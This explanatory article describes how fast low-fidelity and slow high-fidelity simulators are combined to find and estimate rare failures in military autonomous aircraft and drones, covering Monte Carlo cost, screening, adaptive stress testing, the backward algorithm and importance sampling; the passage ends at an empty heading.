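# Combining low- and high-fidelity simulation to find rare failures in military autonomous systems

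## Rare failures, simulator fidelity and the cost of a test run

Multi-fidelity testing is a way to look for rare failures in a complex system by running two or more simulators that differ in speed and realism. A fast simulator, which simplifies sensors, motion or timing, covers many situations quickly. Testers then use a slow, detailed simulator, or a rig with real hardware, to examine the situations that look most worth testing further. The approach matters for autonomous military systems, such as aircraft that choose their own maneuvers, because they may behave well thousands of times and then fail in some unusual combination of conditions. Test teams can't run their most realistic tests often enough to find that combination by chance.

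Engineers disagree about how far to trust the fast simulator. Some use it as a screen and check only the cases it flags. Others use it to guide a statistical estimate but take the final answer from the slow simulator. Some choose between the two simulators for each run as the search proceeds. More skeptical engineers barely use the fast simulator and work mainly with the real software and hardware. Most of the measured evidence comes from civilian driving and engineering models, so applying it to defense requires some extrapolation.

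### Scenarios and failure regions

A scenario is one complete setting of the conditions in a test, including every random disturbance. For example, an uncrewed aircraft flying a mission under its own control might be required to break off when a friendly aircraft crosses its path. A scenario for testing that rule specifies the starting conditions, such as the speeds, headings and heights of both aircraft, the haze and the state of the data link. It also specifies every gust of wind and burst of sensor noise during the flight.

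*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) represents a simulated test as a function $f$ that turns a series of disturbances $x$ into a trajectory, the record of what happened from start to finish. A failure is a trajectory that violates a stated safety property. One example of such a property is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The test is "black-box" because the tester feeds in scenarios and observes results without reasoning about the software inside. Proof methods that analyze the software can in principle show that no failure exists, but they are hard to scale to large systems.

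The failure region is the set of all scenarios in which the system fails according to a given simulator. A different simulator of the same aircraft will generally have a different failure region. A failure region may consist of several separate pieces. For example, the aircraft might fail when the other plane climbs from below through haze and also, for unrelated reasons, when the data link drops during a turn.

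To say how often failures happen, one also needs the nominal distribution, the assumed probability of each scenario in use. The failure probability is then the chance that a scenario drawn from this distribution ends in failure:

$$p = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates the safety property}\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it passes, so its average is the share of failures. As defined, $p$ depends on the nominal distribution as well as on the aircraft. If the same aircraft, with the same software, moves to a theater with more friendly traffic, $p$ changes, although the failure region stays the same.

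### What each test setting leaves out

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately a test captures a system and its environment. Test settings can be roughly ranked by fidelity.

The lowest-fidelity simulators are simplified motion models. Such a model may treat each aircraft as a point with a limited turn rate and replace the camera or radar with a rule such as "detects anything within five kilometers". It can run far faster than real time. It leaves out misread images, late tracks and the finer aerodynamics, and it often replaces the software under test with a short set of rules.

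A full simulation runs the actual autonomy software against detailed physics and synthetic sensor data. It does not include the real sensor, with its particular noise, or the flight computer. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that developers may have optimized the decision software to run only in real time, in which case running the simulation faster makes it less realistic.

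Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real components, such as the flight computer, to a simulated environment, usually in real time. It can expose a decision that is correct but arrives too late. The environment is still synthetic, so an error in the simulated radar return or in the assumed behavior of the other aircraft directly affects the result.

Live trials use real air and real sensors, but they cover a limited set of situations. Range safety requirements exclude many of the most interesting encounters, testers plan the stimuli in advance, and a stand-in plays the opponent. In mixed tests, which fall between the rig and the fully live trial, a real aircraft flies against simulated targets or threats.

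The guidebook describes the whole range of methods as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods can cover large numbers of circumstances only by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

"Low-fidelity" and "high-fidelity" are therefore relative terms. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one that estimates the output as accurately as the task requires, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately, usually with fewer resources. A full software simulation could be the high-fidelity simulator in a study that compares it with a point-mass model, and the low-fidelity one in a study that compares it with a hardware rig.

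Their definition has two consequences for testing. First, both simulators must deliver the same kind of verdict on the same scenario, which takes extra work when the detailed simulator has settings, such as sun angle or processor load, that the simple one lacks. Two scenarios that differ only in sun angle are identical in the simple simulator, even if the aircraft passes in one and fails in the other. Second, accuracy is guaranteed only relative to the high-fidelity simulator. Peherstorfer and colleagues keep that model in the loop so that the final result is as good as if the tester had used it alone. If the hardware rig has the wrong radar model, a multi-fidelity method will reproduce the rig's wrong answer.

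### Why defense feels the problem sharply

Civilian developers face the same trade-off, but a carmaker can collect large amounts of ordinary driving data, while military testers have few live trials to learn from. Seif and colleagues list limits on time, budget and sample size, and note that characterizing a machine learning system across its operating region takes a large set of test data. The failures are also hard to predict. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the US Air Force and Space Force, describes the failure modes of many AI models under corrupted or noisy data as brittle and non-intuitive.

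Adversaries also hide what they intend to do. Corso and colleagues note that testers can estimate the probabilities of disturbances from data or expert knowledge. Data on an enemy's tactics are scarce, however, and the Department of Defense counts large, representative samples of foreign adversary behavior among the hardest data to obtain. It also describes a surveillance aircraft, designed for low-intensity conflict with satellite navigation, that commanders later need in a high-intensity conflict without it. A failure probability computed for the original mission would be of little use for the new one. However many simulations testers run, any failure probability for a combat system depends on a nominal distribution that somebody partly guessed.

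Testers may also lack access to the software, because the organization that tests a military system is usually not the one that built it, and contractors treat much of their software and data as proprietary. Without the software or the documents that describe its interfaces, a government team cannot easily connect the system to its simulators. The team may have to test an imitation instead, in which case even its detailed simulator lacks the part most likely to fail. Program offices can negotiate access in the contract if they plan for it early enough.

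Seif and colleagues, who include an official from the Pentagon's operational test office, address this separation between builder and tester directly. Their paper covers more than a pair of simulators. Defense acquisition produces evidence in stages, from contractor testing through developmental testing to operational testing, and different organizations run these stages with different aims and levels of realism. They propose treating the results from every stage as one body of evidence about how the system will perform in the field.

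The paper illustrates the idea with a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. For tracking people, the levels of fidelity are the original footage and two artificially blurred versions. For vehicles, they are footage from a cheap drone with a low-resolution camera and footage from a better one. The paper maps where in the picture the detector misses or misplaces its targets, and most of the errors are near the edges of the frame. A contractor could share such a map without sharing the training data, and a government tester could use it to decide where to focus the expensive tests.

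From this they derive five actions:

- share higher-level summaries of development data;
- document the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test;
- establish how the models and data sets relate to one another;
- integrate evidence from tests with full, partial and no access to the system's internals;
- develop computational methods that combine the sources.

The paper reports no saving in test runs and does not estimate a failure probability. It says that techniques from fields such as materials design still need to be adapted to AI-based systems. Its other actions depend on the third, because evidence from a low-fidelity test is useful only to the extent that someone has measured how it relates to the high-fidelity test.

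### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A developer who wants to repair the aircraft needs an example of it failing, while an official deciding whether to field it needs to know how often it will fail. These two questions require different amounts of testing. Corso and colleagues formally define the first task as falsification, the search for any disturbance sequence that produces a failure, and the second as failure probability estimation, the computation of $p$. Between the two they place most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failure with the highest probability under the nominal distribution.

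Once the high-fidelity simulator confirms a failure, the result is valid however the search found it, so the search can use any method. A common method is to score each run by its miss distance, the closest approach between the two aircraft, and to steer toward scenarios with smaller miss distances. Runs without a failure then help guide the search, because a miss of 50 meters is more informative than a miss of five kilometers.

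Steering the search toward failures also biases a naive estimate of the failure probability $p$. Suppose a search makes 500 runs and 40 of them fail. The resulting 8% is not an estimate of the aircraft's failure probability, because the search chose its scenarios for being dangerous. Estimating $p$ requires weights that correct for how much more often the search drew each scenario than the nominal distribution would have. Many search algorithms offer no such correction. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that they also tend to settle on one failure, typically the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

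A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. If a tester draws $N$ scenarios at random from the nominal distribution and none fails, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. A steered search that finds none gives no comparable bound, because it may have been steering toward the wrong part of the scenario space.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues against separating the search for failures from the estimation of their probability, because a method that maps the distribution of failures also finds some of them and can identify the most likely one. That is correct, but finding a failure doesn't require mapping the distribution, and doing both may take many more test runs than finding a single failure.

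### The cost of plain random sampling

Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest method, shows most clearly how much extra computation is needed. It draws $N$ scenarios independently from the nominal distribution, runs them all in the high-fidelity simulator, and divides the number of failures by $N$.

Each run contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and a quantity like that has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$. The standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is therefore

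$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

where the approximation holds because $1-p$ is almost 1 for a rare failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the same variance, and adds that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions.

The product $Np$ is the expected number of failures. Precision depends on how many failures turn up, and the successful runs, which are nearly all of them, add very little. A relative error of 10% requires $Np = 100$, or about a hundred failures, which takes a million runs at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the rule of thumb that an error of 10% takes $10^{r+2}$ samples for a probability near $10^{-r}$. The 10% is one standard deviation, so roughly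 one estimate in three will be further off.

If each run takes five minutes on a single real-time rig, a million runs take about 9.5 years of testing day and night. Finding one failure by the same method takes 10,000 runs on average, or five weeks. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 30,000 runs, or three and a half months.

A hundred rigs would cut the 9.5 years to five weeks, if a program could buy and staff them. Accepting an error of 50% would reduce the number of runs to 40,000, which would take about four and a half months on one rig. But these runs test only one version of the software, and developers of AI-based systems retrain and update them often. The National Academies note that a retrained model requires regression testing, which checks again that what used to work still does.

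If a Monte Carlo sample is too small, every estimate it can produce will be far from the true failure probability. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeated a Monte Carlo estimate 30 times for a structural problem with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. With 16,000 samples per repetition, 70% of the repetitions produced no failures and so estimated the probability as zero. The other estimates must have been at least about four times too high, because even one failure in 16,000 samples gives an estimate of about 6 in 100,000.

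The formula does not include the number of conditions that make up a scenario. The Department of Defense guidebook puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates at billions to trillions, but random sampling does not have to test them all. The number of runs it needs depends on how rare failures are and how precise the answer must be. When failures are rare, a low-fidelity simulator might help by indicating where they are likely to be.

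### The aircraft example in numbers

The worked example below uses the uncrewed aircraft that must break off for crossing traffic. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

In the high-fidelity simulator, the aircraft fails in 1 of 10,000 scenarios drawn from the nominal distribution. In the low-fidelity simulator, it fails in 2 of 10,000, and these include 80% of the real failures, meaning those that occur in the high-fidelity simulator. The cost ratio, the cost of a low-fidelity run divided by that of a high-fidelity run, is 1/1,000. If a high-fidelity run takes five minutes, a low-fidelity run takes 0.3 seconds. In a million scenarios, the two simulators would on average agree and disagree as follows.

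| | High-fidelity: failure | High-fidelity: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity: failure | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Low-fidelity: pass | 20 | 999,780 | 999,800 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 120 are spurious failures, which occur only in the low-fidelity simulator, and the 20 are missed failures, which occur only in the high-fidelity one. Precision is the share of low-fidelity failures that also occur in the high-fidelity simulator, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of high-fidelity failures that also occur in the low-fidelity simulator, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. A tester would not know either figure at the outset, because filling in the table directly would take the million high-fidelity runs, which is infeasible.

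The low-fidelity simulator alone runs a million scenarios in about three and a half days. Its roughly 200 reported failures would give an estimated failure probability of 2 in 10,000 with a random error of only 7%, but that estimate would be twice the true probability. Running the simulator for another month would reduce the random error but not this bias. About 1 in 50,000 of the 999,800 reported passes would be a failure the simulator missed.

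## Screening in a fast simulator and confirming in a slow one

Screening is a quick way to find real failures for a developer to repair. The developer searches widely in the fast, low-fidelity simulator, replays only the flagged scenarios in the slow, high-fidelity one, and keeps those that fail there too. In the invented aircraft example, the fast simulator flags one scenario in 5,000, and 40% of the flags are real failures. Finding one confirmed failure therefore takes on average 12,500 fast runs and 2.5 slow ones, about an hour and a quarter in total. Finding one by random sampling in the slow simulator alone takes five weeks.

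The fast simulator does not have to be very accurate for this to work. Each spurious failure adds one five-minute replay. If only 4% of the flagged failures were real and recall stayed the same, the developer would need 25 replays, or about two hours, per confirmed failure. No spurious failure reaches the repair team, because the developer first checks every candidate in the slow simulator. Missed failures are more damaging, since nobody replays a scenario that passed in the fast simulator.

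### From a flagged scenario to a confirmed failure

Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, describe a simple version of the procedure for drones. They test PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that steers a drone around obstacles using a stereo camera. Each test consists of a planned route and a layout of box-shaped obstacles, and counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 meters of an obstacle.

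Their tool draws a layout at random from ranges chosen to force the drone into an S-shaped path. It estimates the flight in a simplified path simulator and discards the layout if the drone stays at least 1.5 meters clear. Otherwise it runs the layout in the full simulator, which can take several minutes, and keeps it if the drone still comes too close. It repeats this until the budget of full simulations runs out. The tool was the overall winner of two drone-testing competitions in 2025.

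A fuller procedure adds a selection step between the search and the replay, because a search that has found one failure tends to produce many near copies of it. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) had this problem when testing small drones in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They ran 11,160 simulated tests of how a drone switches between flight modes, and 77 failed. They grouped the failed runs by similar settings, then picked the run nearest the center of each group and the run farthest from it. Further tests around the selected runs led to 11 distinct failure cases. Three of these were false alarms caused by a gap in the rules for judging whether a run had passed.

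Varied settings do not guarantee varied failures. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, chose obstacle layouts that differed as much as possible from one another. Under the 2026 competition rules, their layouts ranked first for variety on all three missions, but the resulting flight paths ranked only third or fourth. Their fast model predicted only the closest distance to an obstacle, so they could not have selected for different flight paths before the replay, as they could have with a path simulator.

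The tester then translates each selected scenario into the slow simulator's inputs and replays it. If the system fails again, the tester has confirmed the failure. If it passes, the tester can reject the scenario as spurious or try to repair it by adjusting its disturbances until the slow simulator also produces a failure.

One replay may not be enough to confirm a failure. The full drone simulator can give different results for the same layout, so the competition ran each scored test three times and averaged the closest distances. Shrinah and Eder's tool submitted only layouts that had already brought the drone within 1.5 meters once in the full simulator. The competition scored 57 layouts, at most 20 per mission, and the average distance was below 1.5 meters in only 24 of them, according to the results Shrinah and colleagues list. A scenario in the strict sense fixes every random disturbance,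 which this simulator does not let the tester do.

### Why a direct replay can fail

Even two fully repeatable simulators can produce different results for the same scenario. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) built pairs of simulators, each pair differing in one respect. In their test, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 meters per second (25 mph) while a pedestrian steps into the road. The scenario is a list of disturbances that set the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements at each time step.

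In one pair of simulators, the fast one takes 10 steps of 0.5 seconds and the slow one takes 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The fast simulator's list of disturbances is therefore too short for the slow one, so Koren and colleagues repeated each entry five times. The car may still behave differently, because it also chooses its acceleration once per step. It travels 5.6 meters between decisions in the fast simulator, but in the slow one it can start braking up to 0.4 seconds, or about 4.5 meters, earlier. That may be enough to turn a collision into a near miss.

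The simulators can also differ in their state variables. In a second pair, the fast simulator rounds every variable to one decimal place, so a speed change of 0.04 meters per second is lost at each step. In the slow simulator, fifty such changes add up to 2 meters per second.

Noise inputs are the hardest to translate between simulators. In one pair, the car in the slow simulator has a laser scanner with 30 beams, and the noise is a number added to the distance each beam measures. The fast simulator has no beams, so its noise values have no equivalent in the slow one. Koren and colleagues kept the pedestrian's movements and set the noise to zero. If the original collision happened because the car misjudged where the pedestrian was, this translation removes the cause.

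Careful modeling can narrow such gaps. Shrinah and Eder use the same route-planning software and camera settings in both simulators. The full simulator calls the planner every 100 milliseconds, but the planner needs only about 8 milliseconds to compute a path. The fast simulator therefore skips the wait and moves the drone as if 100 milliseconds had passed. It also replaces the flight controller and the aerodynamics with a rule that the drone flies at up to 3 meters per second and covers less ground when it turns sharply. Shrinah and Eder based these assumptions on a rough comparison of a few flights, and they expect a better motion model to improve the estimates.

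Some scenarios cannot be repeated at the next level of testing. When Chambers and colleagues tested their simulated failures on a real six-rotor drone, they left out one that depended on GPS noise, because they could not easily control satellite geometry outdoors, and another because repeating it could have crashed the drone.

### Adaptive stress testing

When failures are rare, random sampling finds candidates slowly, even in a fast simulator. Adaptive stress testing guides the search with a learning program, called the agent, that controls the environment and acts as an opponent to the system under test. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a maneuver by another aircraft, and receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances earn the most reward.

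Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed, nonnegative bonus, $d$ is the miss distance, $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability given the simulation state $s_t$. As in other steered searches, the miss distance guides the agent until it finds a failure. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more probable way to cause it.

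The second stage depends on the third line. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The less likely a disturbance is, the larger its penalty. A disturbance with probability one half has a penalty of 0.7, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 has a penalty of 6.9, about as much as ten of the first kind. Without this term the agent could return useless failures, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment and leaves no way to avoid a crash.

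Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing, to search for the most likely near mid-air collisions between two and three aircraft. They received the system as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They controlled only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the agent could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. A government team that cannot obtain a contractor's source code is in a similar position. Researchers still use the method on closed systems. For example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

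Random seeds are a poor way to carry a failure from one simulator to another. The second simulator draws its random numbers in a different order and for different purposes, so the same seed produces different weather and sensor noise. A tester who plans to replay candidate failures in another simulator has to record the actual disturbances.

### Repairing a candidate with the backward algorithm

Adaptive stress testing can take thousands of runs, which may be too many for a detailed simulator. Koren and colleagues therefore ran it in the fast simulator and used a second method to adapt the resulting failure to the slow one. This second method, the backward algorithm, comes from work by Salimans and Chen in 2018 on learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. In the safety version, the low-fidelity failure serves as the demonstration:

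1. The tester runs the disturbances from the low-fidelity failure in the high-fidelity simulator and records every state along the way. The run may end without a collision, but it should at least come close to one.
2. Training starts ten steps before the end of that run. The agent chooses the remaining disturbances again and again, with some randomness, and tries to cause a failure.
3. When a batch of attempts contains a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier, and the agent continues to train from there.
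4. If the agent uses up its allowed training rounds without a failure, the starting point moves earlier anyway. After five such moves in a row, the tester rejects the candidate as spurious.
5. Training ends when the agent can cause the failure from the beginning of the run.

In a run with steps of 0.1 seconds, the first attempts last only one second. The agent learns the end of the run before the beginning, which splits a long search into a series of short ones. Because the agent can depart from the demonstration, it may find a high-fidelity failure that is similar but not identical to the low-fidelity one.

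The original algorithm moved the starting point only when the agent earned at least as much reward as the demonstration. Koren and colleagues relaxed this rule so that any failure is enough. They also added the allowance for five unsuccessful moves because the end of a low-fidelity run was sometimes too unlike any high-fidelity failure, and starting earlier gives the agent more time to steer toward one.

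The short attempts are possible only if the tester can start the simulator from the middle of a run. Software simulators often allow this, but a real-time hardware-in-the-loop rig may have to run the whole lead-in before every attempt, which removes much of the saving.

### What the backward algorithm saved

Koren and colleagues counted simulation steps instead of runs because many of the backward algorithm's attempts are short. They compared the algorithm with adaptive stress testing run directly in the high-fidelity simulator. In some tests, they also loaded the neural network trained in the fast simulator so that the agent did not start untrained.

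| Difference between the simulators | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps, direct search | High-fidelity steps, backward algorithm from scratch | High-fidelity steps, with loaded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 15,230 (34.0%) |
| Rounded state variables | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 2,840 (6.1%) |
| Tracking filter switched off | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 2,750 (6.1%) |
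| Laser scanner and mapping | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | not possible |

The percentages compare each figure with the direct search. In the third case, the fast simulator lacks the filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements of the pedestrian. The fourth case, with the scanner, has the widest gap between the simulators and the largest saving. The direct search was much harder there, while the pedestrian's movements from the fast simulator remained useful without the noise. A network could not be loaded in that case because the two simulators take different numbers of inputs.

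With the low-fidelity steps included, the two stages took 45,360 steps in the first case, slightly more than the direct search. In the third case, they took almost three times as many steps as the direct search. The method saves time in such cases only if a low-fidelity step runs much faster than a high-fidelity one.

Loading the network trained in the fast simulator was faster than training from scratch in all the results Koren and colleagues report for it, but they also saw several cases in which only training from scratch found a failure. They suspect that the loaded agent had already settled into a narrow range of behavior in the fast simulator and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the loaded network first and training from scratch if it finds no failure.

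They also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed commercial driving simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in the fast simulator, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours, or about nine seconds per step. They did not run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison.

These 2021 results established that a low-fidelity failure can be a useful starting point, but they are thin evidence about complex autonomous systems. Even in DriveSim, the system under test was a simple driver model, a formula that sets the car's acceleration from its desired speed and the distance and relative speed of whatever is ahead. It ignored pedestrians until they entered the street and then treated them as vehicles. All five cases used the same kind of crosswalk encounter. Koren and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread over repeated searches, although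 this kind of learning can vary considerably between attempts. They also argue that the algorithm needs little computation to reject spurious failures, because the early attempts are short, but they did not measure this in any of the cases.

### Sending corrections back to the fast simulator

The procedure so far passes information only from the fast simulator to the slow one. If a replay exposes an error in the fast simulator, the next search will run into it again. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) proposes an algorithm that also passes information from the slow simulator back to the fast one.

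Their algorithm learns a model of each simulator that estimates what happens after each action in each state. It treats an action's outcome as known once it has tried the action enough times. It starts in the least detailed simulator. After ten known outcomes in a row, it moves up to a more detailed one. After five unknown outcomes in a row, it can drop back, provided the outcome is also unknown in the less detailed simulator. What it learned in the less detailed simulator gives it optimistic first estimates in the more detailed one. Once an outcome is known in the more detailed simulator, it replaces the estimate in the less detailed one. At the end, the algorithm checks every failure against the most detailed simulator and discards those that could not happen there.

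Another rule keeps the search from repeating a single failure. Once the algorithm has learned every step of a run, it finds the step where the best action is furthest ahead of the second best and lowers the reward for that action. This gradually shifts the search from that route to others.

Beard and Baheri tested this on a four-by-four grid, where an adversary tries to block or hit a simple agent that is heading for a goal. Some cells contain puddles, in which a move succeeds only 20% of the time, but the low-fidelity simulator ignores this effect. Over 25 trials, the algorithm found up to about six times as many failures per sample early in the search as the same kind of learning with the detailed simulator alone. The advantage disappeared once both had learned the grid. At its strongest setting, the rule against repetition increased the number of failures found by up to about 15%.

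The early advantage is the one that matters for expensive simulators, because a tester with a real rig would never learn the whole problem. But two agents on 16 cells have only 256 possible joint positions, so the algorithm can count samples for each of them. It could not do this for an aircraft, whose speed, height and heading vary continuously. Beard and Baheri name this as a main limitation, along with a planning method that becomes too slow for larger problems.

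### Screening drone tests with learned and reduced models

Recent work on drones has cut screening time further. In their April slides, *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, Shrinah and Bennett (2025) put the time to evaluate 1,000 obstacle layouts at about 100 hours in the full simulator and 1.5 hours in the simplified path simulator. A neural network trained to imitate the path simulator took about 65 seconds.

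Shrinah and colleagues later trained a network directly on results from the full simulator. Such a network is called a surrogate because it predicts the outcome of a run without simulating it. They trained and validated it on 2,716 layouts for a single straight flight, then rotated and shifted other missions so that one leg of each lined up with that flight. They used the network to screen large batches of random layouts, first for small predicted distances and then for variety, and ran the remaining layouts in the full simulator.

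Of 900 full simulations on three missions, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 meters of an obstacle. Of the 2,716 randomly generated simulations used as training data, 265 (about 10%) did. Those training runs would take about 11 days at the speed given in the slides, but screening still finds more close passes when they are included. The combined 3,616 full simulations produced 640 close passes, while a steady 10% rate would have produced about 350. The comparison is rough because the training flights followed a simpler route.

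The network's predictions were often poor. Its typical error was 0.5 meters on the kind of flight it was trained on, but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 meters on the three missions, where the danger threshold was 1.5 meters. The error was smallest on the mission that crosses the obstacle area once and larger on those that cross it two or three times, because the training flights never came back past the same obstacles. Even on the mission with the largest error, 42% of the full simulations were close passes. This supports the argument that an inaccurate screen can be useful if it ranks dangerous layouts above safe ones often enough. The experiment does not measure how many close passes the network wrongly screened out on these missions.

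Another way to build a fast simulator is to keep only what matters for one safety rule. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, studied a drone that should release its parachute whenever the battery is critically low. A bug prevented the release when the drone was outside a certain range of heights. They simulated only two flight modes and two variables, battery level and height. One run took less than half a second, compared with about 24 seconds in a full physics simulation.

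The reduced model broke the rule in 80 of 200 runs with the faulty controller and in none of 200 after the repair. It also reproduced the failure seen in the full simulation. But Sayom and Garcia knew about the bug before they built the model, and they tested only one rule on one drone. A developer who didn't know where the bug was would still have to decide what to leave out of the model. A model with only battery and height, for example, could not have shown a parachute failure caused by crosswind.

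### Failures that exist only in the slow simulator

Koren and colleagues hope that most high-fidelity failures also appear in the fast simulator, but they acknowledge that some may have no close counterpart there. This is the main objection to their method. The backward algorithm starts from a low-fidelity failure and searches nearby, so it may make failures without a counterpart harder to find than a direct search would.

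A screen built on a point-mass model will send the slow simulator many difficult encounters, but it will never select a scenario for causing the camera software to misread an image or the processor to overload. For an autonomous aircraft, these could be among the most important failures.

Screening can also find fewer failures than no screening. In the driving tests reported in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), searching only in the fast simulator produced an average of about 8 confirmed failures per campaign, compared with 74 for searching directly in the slow simulator for the same amount of time. The fast simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times faster, so its speed could do little to make up for the failures it missed.

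Koren and colleagues reply that they aim to find a likely and instructive failure. They do not try to estimate the total failure probability, and they say the bias could be a critical flaw in such an estimate. They add that every failure the backward algorithm found in their comparisons was more probable than the one the direct search found.

That is a good answer for a developer early in a program, when almost any real failure leads to a useful repair. It becomes weaker as repairs accumulate, because once the developer has fixed everything the screen can find, the fast simulator will report no failures, and those that remain will be mostly ones it cannot represent. The comparison of probabilities does not help, because it covers only the failures that each search found and not those that both missed. An estimate of the failure probability also has to account for the scenarios the fast simulator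 passed, so some of the slow runs have to go to them.

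## Using the fast simulator to aim importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester use most of the slow runs on suspected failures and still estimate how often the system fails. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. In the multifidelity version, the tester uses the fast simulator to help choose which scenarios to draw more often, but calculates the estimate only from the slow simulator's results.

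*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) describes using low-fidelity models to determine where to run the high-fidelity model, and the high-fidelity model to determine whether a run there is a failure. This division of labor appeals to people who don't know how good their fast simulator is, because errors in the low-fidelity model make the estimate less efficient but leave it correct on average. That holds provided that the sampling covers the scenarios that matter, which is hard to check in practice.

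### Weights and the ideal biasing distribution

Let $\pi(x)$ be the nominal distribution, and let $I_H(x)$ equal 1 if scenario $x$ fails in the high-fidelity simulator and 0 if it passes. Written as an integral, the failure probability is

$$p = \int I_H(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx$$

Now choose a biasing distribution $q(x)$ that draws suspected failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$p = \int I_H(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\left[I_H(x)\,w(x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}$$

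So the tester can draw $m$ scenarios from $q$, run them in the high-fidelity simulator, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} I_H(x_i)\,w(x_i)$$

The weight $w$ is how often a scenario occurs in use divided by how often the tester draws it. Suppose thick haze occurs in 1 of 1,000 flights, and the tester puts it in half of 200 test runs. Each hazy run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 30 of the 100 hazy runs fail and none of the clear ones do, the estimated failure rate in use is 30 × 0.002 / 200, or 3 in 10,000, compared with a raw failure rate of 15% in the test.

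The variance of the estimate depends on the choice of $q$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\int I_H(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - p^2\right)$$

It falls to zero for the ideal biasing distribution,

$$q^*(x) = \frac{I_H(x)\,\pi(x)}{p}$$

which is the nominal distribution restricted to the high-fidelity failure region. Every scenario drawn from it fails, and every weight equals $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because writing it down requires both the failure region and $p$ itself. It does tell the tester what to imitate: draw only failures, in proportion to how likely they are in use. The low-fidelity simulator has a failure region too, and the tester can afford to explore that one.

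The integral also shows why a bad choice of $q$ does harm, since the ratio $\pi^2/q$ is large where $q$ is much smaller than $\pi$. If the tester draws a failing scenario a hundred times less often than it occurs in use, its weight is 100. If that scenario turns up once in 150 runs, it alone raises the estimated failure probability to 67%.

### The multifidelity algorithm

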